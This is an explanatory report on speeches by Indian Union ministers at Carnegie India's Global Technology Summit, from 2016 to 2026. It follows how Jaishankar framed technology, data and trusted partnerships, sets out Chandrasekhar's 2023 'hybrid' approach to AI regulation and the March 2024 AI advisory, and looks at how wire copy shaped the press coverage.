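# Indian ministers' speeches on technology and AI at Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit

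## The summit and the ministers who speak there

The Global Technology Summit is a conference on technology and international politics in New Delhi. Carnegie India and India's foreign ministry, the Ministry of External Affairs, organise it together. Carnegie India is the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Officials, company executives and academics from India and abroad give speeches, sit on panels or answer a moderator's questions on stage. On the event's home page, Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit*, the organisers give their aim as "a new framework of engagement" that takes in everyone's concerns without hindering innovation. This aim is broad enough to cover chips, payments, vaccines and satellites as well as artificial intelligence.

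The audience is more select than large. According to Carnegie India's *GTS Report 2025* (2025), 2,002 people attended the ninth edition in person over two days, more than at any earlier edition. Ninety-eight people spoke, and more than 180 took part in closed-door sessions.

India's national (Union) government has cabinet ministers, who head ministries, and junior ministers, called ministers of state. State governments also have ministers, and several from Karnataka have spoken at the summit. The count below excludes them because they do not speak for India.

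### From Bengaluru to New Delhi

The first summit took place on 6 and 7 December 2016 in Bengaluru, the centre of India's software industry. Carnegie India's *2016 Global Technology Summit* (2016) credits the foreign ministry with "supporting" the event but does not include an agenda. A preview in IBTimes India (2016) listed S. Jaishankar as a keynote speaker. He was then foreign secretary, the ministry's top civil servant, and not yet a minister. The only minister the preview named among the leading delegates was from Israel.

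Jaishankar was still foreign secretary at the second summit. Its theme paired technology with diplomacy, according to Carnegie India's *2017 Global Technology Summit* (2017). Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit 2017 Agenda* (2017) lists him as opening the first day alongside Japan's ambassador. Suresh Prabhu, the commerce minister and the first Union minister on any surviving agenda, sent a recorded video for a fifteen-minute slot that afternoon.

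No Union minister came in 2018. The keynote speaker was A. Gitesh Sarma, a senior foreign ministry official, who spoke for ten minutes, according to Carnegie India's *2018 Global Technology Summit* (2018). Jaishankar had become foreign minister by December 2019 but did not travel to Bengaluru. The timetable in Carnegie India's *2019 Global Technology Summit* (2019) lists ten minutes for him by videolink, followed by a half-hour keynote by T. S. Tirumurti, an official of his ministry.

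The pandemic moved the fifth edition online, and Jaishankar took a larger part in it than before. In Carnegie India's *2020 Global Technology Summit* (2020), he gives the inaugural address and then talks with William Burns, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. He has had a leading part in every edition since. Carnegie India's *2021 Global Technology Summit* (2021) covers the sixth, which was based in New Delhi and ran partly online. The next two also met in New Delhi, and Carnegie India's *2022 Global Technology Summit* (2022) and *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023) record them session by session.

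Carnegie India calls the summit annual but did not hold one in 2024. The ninth edition took place in April 2025, sixteen months after the eighth, and Carnegie India's *2025 Global Technology Summit* (2025) gives the programme. For the tenth, in December 2026, Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026) announced a focus on consolidating partnerships while countries rearrange their supply chains. *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2* (2026), by the news agency IANS, gave the theme as Pravaah, Hindi for "flow", and the format as more than 25 public discussions and ten closed-door sessions.

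The Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue is easy to confuse with the summit, but it is a smaller, separate event. It deals with the more technical side of policy and has its own reports for 2024 and 2025. Its 2025 meeting was held on 11 December, between the ninth and tenth summits.

### What co-hosting means for the speaker list

By the fifth edition, the ministry had gone from supporting the summit to co-hosting it. Eastern Eye's *Carnegie India organises global technology summit* described it as a co-host, as did the press release for the sixth edition, GlobeNewswire's *Boris Johnson S Jaishankar Nivruti Rai and More to Speak* (2021). India's embassies also advertised the event. A notice in Slovenia, Embassy of India in Ljubljana's *Virtual Global Technology Summit 2020* (2020), said the summit was meant partly to "project India's strengths and concerns", which is blunter than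 anything in Carnegie India's own description. Carnegie prints under its agendas that it takes no institutional positions on public policy, so a minister's speech there commits the government and not the think tank.

Carnegie India's home page does not describe how the two hosts choose speakers, but the agendas show that someone from the foreign ministry opened every edition from 2017 to 2025, apart from the organisers' welcome. Counting each minister once per edition, those agendas list eighteen appearances by Union ministers, thirteen of them by Jaishankar or his ministers of state. This need not mean that the ministry keeps others away, since a co-host's own ministers are the easiest to get.

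Co-hosting probably also helps attract foreign guests. In 2021 Jaishankar welcomed Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, who gave a special address. In 2022 ministers from Britain, Singapore and Japan had their own slots.

| Edition | Dates and place | Theme | Union ministers and form of appearance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6–7 December 2016, Bengaluru | The Future of India's Digital Economy | None among the leading delegates in the preview | Carnegie India event page; IBTimes India preview |
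| 2nd | 7–8 December 2017, Bengaluru | The Road Ahead: Navigating Technology and Diplomacy | Suresh Prabhu, commerce (video message) | Carnegie India agenda |
| 3rd | 17–19 December 2018, Bengaluru | Technology and Society: Getting the Balance Right | None | Carnegie India agenda |
| 4th | 4–6 December 2019, Bengaluru | The Future of Data | S. Jaishankar, foreign affairs (message by videolink) | Carnegie India agenda |
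| 5th | 14–18 December 2020, online | Geopolitics of Technology | Jaishankar (address, conversation) | Carnegie India agenda |
| 6th | 14–16 December 2021, New Delhi and online | Global Meets Local | Jaishankar (welcome to Boris Johnson, conversation); Rajkumar Ranjan Singh, minister of state for foreign affairs (keynote); V. Muraleedharan, same rank and ministry (keynote); Meenakashi Lekhi, same rank and ministry (conversation); Dharmendra Pradhan, education and skills (short "intervention") | Carnegie India agenda |
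| 7th | 29 November–1 December 2022, New Delhi | Geopolitics of Technology | Jaishankar (address, conversation, second conversation at a book launch); Lekhi (address); R. R. Singh (address) | Carnegie India agenda |
| 8th | 4–6 December 2023, New Delhi | Geopolitics of Technology | Jaishankar (address, conversation); Rajnath Singh, defence (video message); R. R. Singh (address); Lekhi (address); Rajeev Chandrasekhar, minister of state for electronics and IT (conversation) | Carnegie India agenda |
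| 9th | 10–12 April 2025, New Delhi | Sambhavna ("possibilities") | Jaishankar (address, conversation); Piyush Goyal, commerce (conversation) | Carnegie India agenda |
| 10th | 2–4 December 2026, New Delhi | Pravaah ("flow") | Jaishankar (keynote address); no full speaker list | IANS report of the official statement |

A remark's weight depends partly on whether the minister made it in an address or a conversation. A minister can prepare an address and clear it with officials beforehand. In a conversation, the moderator, often Carnegie India's director Rudra Chaudhuri, picks the subjects and the minister answers on the spot, so a minister may talk about AI because he or she was asked.

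The 2022 agenda labels a talk by Rajesh Bansal a "Ministerial Address", but he ran the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub and was not a minister. Chandrasekhar sat on a panel about data in 2020 as a member of parliament for the ruling party, so only his 2023 conversation counts as a minister's.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister for electronics and information technology, is not on any agenda from 2017 to 2025, although four of those editions took place after he took over the ministry in July 2021. His predecessor, Ravi Shankar Prasad, is not on the earlier agendas either. The evidence for 2026 is thinner, because Carnegie India's announcement names no speakers and the IANS story mentions only one minister, Jaishankar. A minister could also have been added late or visited a closed-door session without appearing on an agenda. Still, no agenda supports attributing a summit speech to Vaishnaw,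 so any remark of his on AI needs to be traced to where he made it.

### Two ministries with different jobs

His absence is understandable because the Ministry of External Affairs, not his own ministry, co-hosts the summit. The Ministry of External Affairs handles India's relations with other states, including agreements on technology, and officials from its division for new, emerging and strategic technologies have sat on several summit panels. When Jaishankar talks about AI, he mainly discusses which countries India can work with and how the technology affects their relative power.

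The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology makes domestic AI and data policy. It also ran the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, which was separate from Carnegie India's summit and a much larger diplomatic event. Vaishnaw chaired the press conference beforehand, according to the ministry's *India AI Impact Summit Receives Phenomenal Global Response*. The ministry also answers questions in Parliament about AI governance. In December 2025 its minister of state, Jitin Prasada, said in one such answer that the AI summit would produce long-term recommendations rather than immediate binding rules (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

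The foreign and IT ministries' subjects overlap. At the 2025 summit, an IT ministry official, Sushil Pal, sat on the panel about TRUST, a framework for technology cooperation between India and the United States, which seems to fall under the foreign ministry. Digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange, also involves both ministries. Anish Kumar, an adviser in the foreign ministry, spoke on panels about it in 2023 and 2025, and an IT ministry official sat on a separate panel about it in each of those years.

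The IT ministry has also taken part in Carnegie India's summit, mostly by sending civil servants. Its secretary, S. Krishnan, gave keynotes in 2023 and 2025, and in 2025 he also joined the panel on India's plans for the AI summit. A survey limited to ministers' speeches would miss much of what the government said about AI rules at Carnegie India's event.

### What record survives

A recording is the best evidence of what a minister said because it includes the questions, his hesitations and anything he added to his prepared text. Carnegie India posted videos alongside the 2020 sessions and linked to recordings of the 2025 discussions. The foreign ministry publishes transcripts of many of Jaishankar's speeches and conversations. Transcripts are easier to search and quote, but official ones can be tidied, so the recording should be preferred where the two differ.

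An agenda can show only that a person had a slot, and its day, format and moderator. Pages for past editions are more reliable than previews because Carnegie India wrote or revised them after the event. In 2020 Eastern Eye named Piyush Goyal among the prominent speakers, but the agenda lists no session for him.

Carnegie India has also published a report on every edition from the first to the ninth. The reports are useful for attendance figures and summaries of the debates, but they are the hosts' own account of the event.

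Most people in India who hear of a minister's speech at the summit do so through the press, and much of that coverage begins as a wire report. A news agency sends a reporter or rewrites an official statement, then distributes the story to subscribers, who can print it whole, shorten it or give it a new headline. On 3 December 2025 the agency ANI announced that month's Innovation Dialogue. The Tribune ran the story as *Carnegie India to host Global Technology Summit an innovation dialogue in Delhi* (2025). Lokmat Times (2025) and LatestLY (2025) ran it too, with the same awkward phrase, "Global Technology Summit (GTS) an innovation dialogue", so the three reports count as one source.

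Copied news stories are harder to spot when the headline changes. Free Press Journal's *India To Host 10th Global Technology Summit In New Delhi* (2026) is the IANS story on the tenth edition, republished the same day with AI and innovation added to the headline. Such copying hardly matters for an announcement, but it matters for a speech because every reprint repeats the agency reporter's choice of quotations and any mishearing. A sentence that appears in twenty newspapers may rest on one person's notes.

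A house byline does not prove that an outlet did its own reporting either. Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026), by its "Open Bureau", and Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026) both covered Jaishankar's address of 3 December 2026, and the main point in both was capabilities and trusted partnerships. Two journalists may have heard the same emphasis, or both desks may have worked from agency copy, just as they used agency photographs, from ANI and PTI.

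## 2020 to 2022: technology becomes a matter of foreign policy

Indian and Chinese troops clashed on their disputed border in 2020, and India responded partly through technology policy. Over the next few years, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2024), a German political foundation, it banned hundreds of Chinese apps, including TikTok, restricted Chinese investment and required telecom equipment to come from "trusted sources". Jaishankar opened the fifth summit online on 14 December 2020, less than six months after the first bans. He did not name China in his remarks, although the moderator, Rudra Chaudhuri, and his fellow speaker, William Burns, both did.

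The Embassy of India in Manila published the full official transcript as *EAM's remarks at the Global Technology Summit* (EAM stands for external affairs minister). The transcript is unedited, with inaudible gaps and some clear mishearings, such as "jobless groups" for what must have been "jobless growth", so its line of argument is more reliable than its exact wording.

### The argument of December 2020

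Jaishankar began by saying that power was spread among more countries than before and that international institutions, above all the United Nations, were losing credibility. Globalisation had created winners and losers within societies and among nations, and he saw much of current politics as a reaction to that. He did not think countries could opt out of globalisation, and he was concerned with how to make it fairer.

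He said technology had connected countries and, in doing so, let them reach inside one another's borders. National security used to concern external threats, but the distinction between domestic and external had "effectively vanished". Later in the session he said security now also covered health, since Covid, as well as data and the networks that connect countries. People in the Gulf, which he had visited two weeks earlier, worried about food supplies, while India worried about energy. Some countries had begun using finance and trade to put pressure on others. But states that depend on each other are also less able to retaliate, and he thought very few still had real freedom of action.

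If a partner can reach into a country's homes, that country has to know how the partner will behave, so Jaishankar also discussed trust. He said it "is shaped by behavior", by a state's record, and by what he called sociology, meaning how the state conducts itself at home. He did not believe a state could behave one way towards its own people and another way abroad. He gave India's relationship with the United States as his example of trust that had grown.

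Chaudhuri had asked how like-minded countries could get past their disagreements over data. Jaishankar replied that trust was not a problem between India and the United States, but he did not address the disagreements. Burns had come closer to an answer a few minutes earlier, when he suggested that such countries could at least coordinate their data policies without making them identical.

Jaishankar said the foreign ministry had created a division about a year earlier to follow technologies with political and strategic consequences, and the international debates and negotiations about them. When Chaudhuri proposed a new international compact on technology driven by India, Jaishankar doubted that the times suited grand agreements and said he judged even his foreign policy by how many jobs it produced. He thought small groups of countries could solve some problems, but that a reformed multilateral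 system would serve the world better.

### Atmanirbhar Bharat and the charge of turning inward

The government's policy of Atmanirbhar Bharat, or "self-reliant India", aims to build more economic and industrial capacity at home. Critics had seen it as a retreat from the world, and Chaudhuri asked how it fit with India's professed belief that the world is one family.

Jaishankar first replied by pointing to history, saying that every major economy that had modernised in the past 150 years, from Meiji Japan to the Soviet Union and the Asian tigers, had done so by connecting with the world, and that India had done too little of this. Nobody serious, he said, could think of building strength by staying at home, least of all in technology. The Soviet Union is an odd example, because it bought foreign machinery and expertise to industrialise so that it would need foreigners less, which is close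 to what the critics suspected India of wanting.

Jaishankar then read out President-elect Joe Biden's promise, from an interview with the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman, to invest in America first, with government research money for energy, biotechnology, advanced materials and artificial intelligence. This is the transcript's only mention of AI. Jaishankar argued that India had the same aspiration and the same right to it. The argument answers the charge of hypocrisy well but is less effective as reassurance, because Biden ruled out new trade agreements in the same passage until the United States had made major investments at home, and Jaishankar went on to complain that Indian firms struggled to get into foreign markets. If every large economy builds at home first, India's exporters have fewer places to sell.

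His practical defence concerned manufacturing, which he said had eroded over twenty years while trade arrangements exposed Indian industry to subsidised imports. He said free trade agreements took time, and that the government was meanwhile easing the rules for business and offering incentives to hardware makers so that global companies would route their supply chains through India. He called self-reliance and openness "two sides of the same coin", and said India should no longer be "just a market for others". He said the motive was partly ambition and partly security.

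The Week's *Every major economy modernised by connecting with the world* (2020) put the historical claim in its headline and described the self-reliance policy in the minister's terms. It omitted the criticism he was answering and the comparison with Biden. Its only point about trust was that the subject had become sensitive.

### The 2021 conversation with C. Raja Mohan

A year later, Jaishankar spoke twice on the summit's first day. In his welcome to Boris Johnson, he called technology a measure of a nation's standing and said it posed unique challenges for democracies. NDTV's *Technology a double-edged sword*, an agency story, noted that he did not specify those challenges.

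He then talked with C. Raja Mohan, a foreign-policy scholar who at the time directed the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore. *Quad partnership a ‘real, contemporary arrangement’ to look at present issues*, published by ThePrint, the summit's digital partner, is the fullest account. Covid dominated the discussion of supply chains. Jaishankar said countries had shut down or raised barriers, and everyone "woke up to the extent of our exposure". The lessons he drew were to shorten supply chains and build more capacity at home.

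Raja Mohan also asked about separating the Indian and Chinese economies. Jaishankar thought "decoupling" was the wrong word because businesses were too entangled for it. He expected "hedging and de-risking" instead. According to a second agency story on NDTV, he added that this meant several supply chains and more transparent options. His position is much milder than his 2020 language about weaponised trade would suggest, and it follows from his earlier point that interdependence limits what a state can do. India would keep buying from China while making sure it had other suppliers.

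The Quad, which groups India with the United States, Japan and Australia, was his model of a useful partnership. He praised it for being loose and working on practical matters such as vaccines, student exchanges and start-ups. He expected a newer grouping with Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States to focus partly on technology too.

Jaishankar said that India could not have economic growth without commensurate growth in employment, and that jobless growth is not growth. He had made the same point in 2020. He gave priority to domestic supply chains mainly because they employ people, and security was an additional reason. ThePrint misquoted the first remark as "commensurate economic growth", but *Politics, rivalries are a challenge to globalisation, says EAM Jaishankar* (Dev, 2021) and Republic World (2021) both have "employment growth", which fits the remark about jobless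 growth that followed.

There are fewer records of what the other ministers said. Meenakashi Lekhi, a minister of state for foreign affairs, discussed cryptocurrency the next day. A sponsored BloombergQuint article, *Carnegie India’s Global Technology Summit Lays Roadmaps For Global Meets Local*, quoted her as saying that if people used it for cyberattacks on India or for drug trafficking, "I need to stop all that". The agenda lists her colleague Rajkumar Ranjan Singh as speaking on digital education, and Dharmendra Pradhan, the education minister, on skills and inclusion. Lekhi spoke again in 2022. According to a Zee News headline on Carnegie India's press list, she told the audience that India was "showing its might and transforming the world" as it took over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

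### The 2022 speech: data and "trusted geographies"

By the seventh summit the argument had become more about India's own rise. A draft programme from the Embassy of India, Dublin gave Jaishankar ten minutes for an address on 29 November 2022 and 35 for another conversation with Raja Mohan. (The draft also had Rajeev Chandrasekhar of the IT ministry down for a keynote, "TBC", but he is not on the final agenda.)

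The day before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jaishankar said that India's rise was "deeply linked to the rise of Indian technology". *Technology No Longer Agnostic, Has Strong Political Connotation* (2022), a PTI news agency story published by Swarajya, lists his examples: semiconductors, 5G, artificial intelligence, commercial space launches and satellites. He had earlier quoted AI as an American priority, and he now included it on India's own list, though only as one item among several.

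He went further on data than in 2020. He said Indians had woken up in the past two years to the question of where their data resides, who processes it and what they do with it. ThePrint reported that he used this to explain the app bans of 2020, again without naming China. He said the government had acted because it was worried about where the data was going, which was now a matter of national security and no longer of business. He predicted that people would hear more about "trusted geographies", meaning places where a country is willing to send its data.

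Jaishankar returned to the 2020 remark about sociology in a stronger form, declaring the "Westphalian model" of international relations over. Under that model, states treat each other as equals and as black boxes whose internal affairs don't concern outsiders. He argued that what happens inside the box does matter when technology lets states reach into one another. This is a striking argument from an Indian foreign minister, since India usually defends sovereignty against outside scrutiny. It also applies to India. A foreign government could ask who processes its citizens' data in India and under what law, and in November 2022 India's data protection law was still a draft bill.

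He also said that India had given free grain to 800 million people and paid benefits directly to 450 million, and that countries in Africa and Latin America were interested in the digital systems behind these programmes. He added that India would use its G20 presidency to raise the concerns of poorer countries.

### How the press reported the 2022 speech

Most readers would have seen a shorter version of the speech. ANI's story opened with India's rise and the question about data. Firstpost's *Global technology summit 2022* (2022) and Organiser's *Rise of India linked to rise of technology* (2022) ran it almost word for word, including the misspellings "Jaishnakar" and "Eupraon-made". Telangana Today carried it under ANI's byline as *Rise of India linked to rise of technology* (2022). NewsX reworded the opening and some of the linking sentences but kept "Eupraon-made". IANS issued a much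 shorter version, which Lokmat Times published automatically from the agency's feed as *India more conscious than ever about its data usage* (2022).

Jaishankar and Carnegie India also posted a six-point written summary, which South Asia Times reproduced in *Technology is not agnostic* (2022). The summary is the only one of these accounts that includes his remarks on supply chains. He wrote that Covid, conflict and climate change had made resilience and reliability essential, and that the "Nagoya model" was under challenge, apparently referring to the just-in-time production of Toyota, which is based near Nagoya.

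| Account | Where data goes | App bans, "trusted geographies" | AI | Supply chains | G20 and poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANI, in Firstpost and others | Yes | No | In a list of technologies that shaped geopolitics | No | No |
| PTI, in Swarajya | Yes | No | In a list of Indian technologies | No | Yes |
| IANS, in Lokmat Times | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ThePrint | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
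| Six-point summary, in South Asia Times | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The most important omission is the app bans. A reader who doesn't know about them would take the line about where data resides as a general worry about privacy, when it is defending a particular decision against a particular country.

ANI also wrote that he "emphasised that data is the new oil", and IANS wrote much the same. But in the quotation both agencies printed, he only mentions the phrase as something people may say, before making the point that technology is political.

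The New Indian Express' *We can't remain agnostic to technology* (2022) is probably not separate reporting. Its opening sentence matches PTI's, and the words it quotes him as speaking match the second of his six written points almost exactly.

### Self-reliance against trusted partners

Self-reliance and trusted partnership are both meant to reduce the risk that someone abroad could cut India off or spy on it, but they require different spending. A government can rely on trusted partners for some goods and spend its money elsewhere, whereas making those goods itself costs more, at least at first, and may require keeping its partners' products out. When Jaishankar asked in 2021 whether any country should risk "such a huge exposure to foreign sources", he made no exception for friendly countries.

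His answer, as ThePrint reported it, was that "the more capabilities you have, the more attractive you are as a partner." This is convincing for engineers, start-ups and factories that foreign companies build in India, where both sides gain. It does not work for tariffs or subsidies that reduce a partner's sales. He acknowledged this tension and said a country should be open, but only up to the point where its own capacities "get hollowed out". He did not say how to tell when an industry has reached that point, so the limit could justify protecting almost any industry.

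In 2022 he named three criteria for choosing partners: who gives India access, who offers it markets and who collaborates with it. These concern what India gains, whereas his test of trust concerns what a partner might do to India, so a country can meet the criteria and fail the test, or the reverse. According to ThePrint, he told the same audience that India would share data only with those who kept it secure. This suggests that security rules out some countries for data and the three criteria decide among the rest, but he did not say whether the same applied to chips or telecom equipment.

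## 2023: how to regulate AI

When Jaishankar spoke in November 2022, artificial intelligence was one item on a list of Indian technologies. At the eighth summit, sessions on AI regulation, computing power, military uses and workforce skills took up most of the third and last day, 6 December 2023. Carnegie India wrote in its agenda that the global debate on AI had "transformed over the last year".

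Much of that change followed from ChatGPT, but Britain probably influenced the timing. On 1 and 2 November the British government had held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 governments, including India's and China's, signed a joint declaration. Carnegie had helped behind the scenes. Its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023) that its staff had argued for an international panel of scientists and for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to bring developing countries into the discussion, and New Delhi was an obvious place to do it. He moderated an AI panel on the opening day of the Global Technology Summit.

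On 12 December, the Indian government was to host a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of 28 countries and the European Union, and it hoped the meeting would produce a declaration.

### Jaishankar defers to a colleague

Jaishankar opened the summit on 4 December. According to an ANI wire report published by ThePrint, he spoke mostly about digital public infrastructure. He credited it with "democratising technology" and pointed to the volume of transactions on UPI, India's instant payment system. He conceded that India was still catching up in many areas, because its economic reforms had begun three decades earlier and had not been about technology.

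He spoke briefly about regulation, saying that many technologies have downsides and that countries had responded to them in the past with "regimes, treaties and rules". In ANI's account, he did not say whether AI needed a treaty or what one should contain. He said he was pleased that the summit would debate responsible AI, and he called Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for electronics and IT, "absolutely the right person" to give the government's view.

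*India stresses the need to democratize technology* (2023), from the Cuban news agency Prensa Latina, reported that he wanted regulation to avoid the effects of one party monopolising technology. ANI mentioned only "competitive aspects" that governments had to manage, so the word "monopolization" may be Prensa Latina's interpretation.

On supply chains, he extended his 2020 complaint that India should not be just a market for others. He said a globalised economy "means dispersed production", not production at the centre and consumption everywhere else. He also defended India's relationship with Russia, which he said "has saved us many times". This defence complicates his idea of trusted partners, since the United States was India's main partner in new technology and Russia had been a partner for nearly sixty years.

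### Chandrasekhar's conversation with Evan Feigenbaum

Chandrasekhar spoke two days later, in a conversation with Evan Feigenbaum, the Carnegie Endowment's vice president for studies. The fullest account is the government's press release, which Nagaland Tribune published as *India does not believe in adopting a ‘one-size-fits-all model’* (2023). It consists mainly of long quotations from the minister and omits Feigenbaum's questions, so a reader cannot tell which subjects Chandrasekhar raised himself.

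He called AI "a kinetic enabler of our digital economy", apparently meaning that it would speed up growth already under way. He said the digital economy had grown from 4% of India's GDP in 2014 to 11%, and he expected it to reach 20% by 2026. He listed uses in health care, farming, education, security and translation. He also admitted that India lacked the capacity to train large models, and said the government was working on a strategy that included more graphics processors, the chips used to train them, in both public and private hands. Sharma and Ramann (2023) had raised the same weakness in *AI for All, Beyond the Global North*, a Carnegie India essay written for the summit. They argued that India needed a comprehensive strategy to lead in AI governance, because other jurisdictions had more infrastructure and had already begun setting norms.

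Chandrasekhar based his approach to regulation on what he called guardrails, chiefly safety and trust. He was glad that these had dominated the discussion at Bletchley Park, but he did not want India to "demonize" AI by looking at it only in those terms. CIOTechOutlook's *India Should Embrace AI's Potential Says IT Minister* (2023) reports a blunter remark, missing from the press release, that he was worried that governments, "when they react, tend to overreact". He wanted guardrails that people could easily understand and regulators could easily apply, and in this version he added accountability to safety and trust.

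In his most widely reported remark, he said, "Neither the European model nor the American model works for us." India would instead try a "hybrid approach", combining the American practice of letting the market regulate with the European priority on citizens' rights.

It is unclear what Chandrasekhar meant by the American half of this hybrid. In the same conversation, he said India was moving away from "the abstract concept of self-regulation" and would hold platforms legally accountable for safety and trust. The two statements are compatible if he meant that companies could launch products without permission but would be legally liable for any harm that followed. He did not say so in any of the published quotations, and within three months his ministry had asked companies to get permission first.

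His examples of harm were misinformation, deepfakes and the "general toxicity of the Internet". On 5 December, the day before the conversation, he met online platforms to review their progress against deepfakes since a first meeting on 24 November, according to ThePrint's *Union Minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar spearheads efforts against deepfakes with Digital India Dialogues*.

Asked about semiconductors at the end, he said that India was "almost catching up for 70 years of neglect". This was optimistic, since by his own account the policy dated only from January 2022. He called manufacturing the "holy grail" but gave equal weight to packaging, in which a factory encloses finished chips and connects them to other parts. He also expected AI-optimised chips to replace today's standard processor families, which would give a latecomer in chip design a better chance.

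### His warning at Bletchley Park

Five weeks earlier, on 1 November, Chandrasekhar had taken a different emphasis at the British summit. *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023), an ANI report carried by ThePrint, describes his speech to the plenary. He said governments had learned over the previous ten to fifteen years that letting innovation "get ahead of regulation" had exposed them to the toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation found on social media, and he did not want that repeated with AI. He asked for greater accountability for "user harm", whether AI or the wider internet caused it.

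At Bletchley Park he warned against regulating too late, and in New Delhi he warned against regulating too much. A government can reasonably fear both, and in Britain, too, he had called AI "the next big opportunity". But the two fears are reasons for different policies when a new model is about to come out and nobody yet knows what harm it will do.

He seems to have dealt with this by being strict about platforms and lenient about AI. At a conference in Bengaluru later that December, he again told his audience not to demonise AI and said that the time for self-regulation by social media had long passed, according to Storyboard18's *Rajeev Chandrasekhar MoS IT cautions against creating a narrative that demonises AI*. This separation is hard to maintain in practice, because Google and Meta both run large platforms and build AI models, and a chatbot can produce the misinformation that a platform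 spreads.

The British programme also covered AI risk in more depth than his recorded remarks in New Delhi. ANI said he would join a discussion on the misuse of frontier (most advanced) models, including how they could aid biological and cyber attacks. The Indian reports of 6 December don't mention either kind of attack.

### One set of rules or many

Chandrasekhar wanted governments to agree on "a common protocol or framework for AI" within six months, between the GPAI meeting and the next safety summit, due in South Korea in May 2024. Abhishek Singh, a senior IT ministry official, had explained India's interest on Cuéllar's panel on 4 December. ThePrint's *Global framework required to leverage the opportunities of AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that without a global framework the technology "may get limited to a few companies or a few countries". He thought the G7, the G20, the United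 States and the Bletchley summit had all produced texts with common elements, and that somebody needed to bring them together.

Singh told ThePrint on the sidelines that the principles needing global consensus included access to computing power, secure and accessible datasets, unbiased algorithms and ways to assess AI products. He said the government looked at domestic regulation from the "point of user harm" and wanted a light touch. Access to computing power is an unusual regulatory principle, but the ministry saw a global agreement partly as a way for India to get resources it lacked.

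The companies wanted common rules for another reason. Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at the AI company Anthropic, warned that if countries regulated very differently, companies might be unable to offer their models in some of them, with consequences for trade and security. MediaNama, an Indian site that covers technology policy, led its report with this warning. Google's Markham Cho Erickson told the summit that safety rules made in one jurisdiction affect people in another, and that governments should first agree on high-level principles. (He is not on the published agenda, which lists a different Google executive.) Marcus Bartley Johns of Microsoft thought differing rules would slow the spread of good ideas from countries like India and hurt small firms most, because they have to convince investors that the rules will still be predictable in a year or two.

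All three companies would save money under a single set of rules, which is a reason to treat their argument with some caution but does not refute it. Johns's point about small firms holds regardless of who makes it. Sellitto's point applies only to rules strict enough to keep a model out of a country, and most national differences are milder than that. Melinda Claybaugh of Meta, however, said a one-size-fits-all approach would not work, and suggested that governments find the gaps in their existing laws on privacy, copyright and bias.

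Sellitto also proposed that companies first regulate themselves according to risk, and that governments later turn this into legal requirements for the more powerful systems. Johanna Weaver, of the Australian National University, doubted that a risk-based approach could work for frontier models. She said that estimating risk means estimating probabilities, and that nobody can predict how such models will behave.

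MediaNama reports no reply from a minister. Chandrasekhar's conversation came before the regulation panel on the agenda, so he had already spoken when Sellitto raised the problem. The panel's moderator, Amlan Mohanty of Carnegie India, cited the "hybrid" remark, but as an example of how approaches differed. Chandrasekhar's earlier remarks only partly address the companies' problem. A common framework could settle the principles and leave enforcement to each country, but differences in enforcement can keep a product off the market just as differences in principle can.

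### The other speakers and the press

Rajnath Singh, the defence minister, sent a video message on 5 December. According to Asianet Newsable's *Global Technology Summit 2023* (2023), which does not mention AI, he said new technology should be inclusive and democratic and should not remain the property of one nation. He called for more knowledge sharing and stronger patent protection, without explaining how to balance the two. He also invited private companies to invest in defence research and called technology a "gamechanger" in Ukraine and in the war between Israel and Hamas.

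The agenda does not summarise the addresses by Lekhi and Rajkumar Ranjan Singh or the keynote, "India's Digital Age", by Krishnan of the IT ministry, so it is unclear from the agenda whether any of the three discussed AI. Nivruti Rai, who ran Invest India, the national investment promotion agency, said that bias, manipulation and malware called for a legal framework. She also recommended technical safeguards such as federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. The government later called this combination of law and engineering a "techno-legal approach".

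News outlets emphasised different parts of the summit. ANI's story on the opening led with digital public infrastructure and left responsible AI until near the end. CIOTechOutlook focused on the warning against demonising AI. *Hybrid EU-US model of AI regulation is the best approach for India* (Patel, 2023), published by the regulatory news service MLex, described the hybrid model as partly "allowing industry to regulate itself". That description omits Chandrasekhar's remark about leaving self-regulation behind.

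CIOTechOutlook's headline and MediaNama's article also called him the IT minister, a post that Ashwini Vaishnaw held. Anyone searching the coverage later could easily attribute his summit remarks to Vaishnaw.

### The advisory of March 2024

On 1 March 2024 the IT ministry (MeitY) sent online platforms an advisory on AI. MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) describes it as a continuation of an advisory of 26 December. The ministry also complained that platforms were failing in their existing duties, and newly told them to obtain the government's "explicit permission" before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. A Reuters story in Cyprus Mail, *India asks tech firms to seek approval before releasing unreliable AI tools* (2024), noted that a week earlier a senior minister had attacked Google's Gemini chatbot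 over one of its answers.

Besides the permission rule, *India's foray into regulating AI*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), lists other measures in the advisory, including a suggested pop-up telling users that the output might be wrong, labels to trace deepfakes to their source, and a ban on AI that discriminated or threatened the integrity of elections. A general election was weeks away, and platforms had fifteen days to report what they had done. Advisories are not binding under Indian law, but this one threatened penalties under binding laws.

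Startups immediately objected to the advisory. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India" (IPRMENTLAW, 2024). Chandrasekhar then wrote on X that the rule applied only to large platforms, not to startups. The advisory did not include this limit or define "untested".

The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. Deccan Herald's *AI advisory IT ministry removes requirement for govt permission* (2024) quotes the new wording, under which companies could release unreliable models once they had labelled the output as possibly wrong. The ministry also dropped the status reports but kept the threat of prosecution, which according to IAPP now extended to users as well as platforms.

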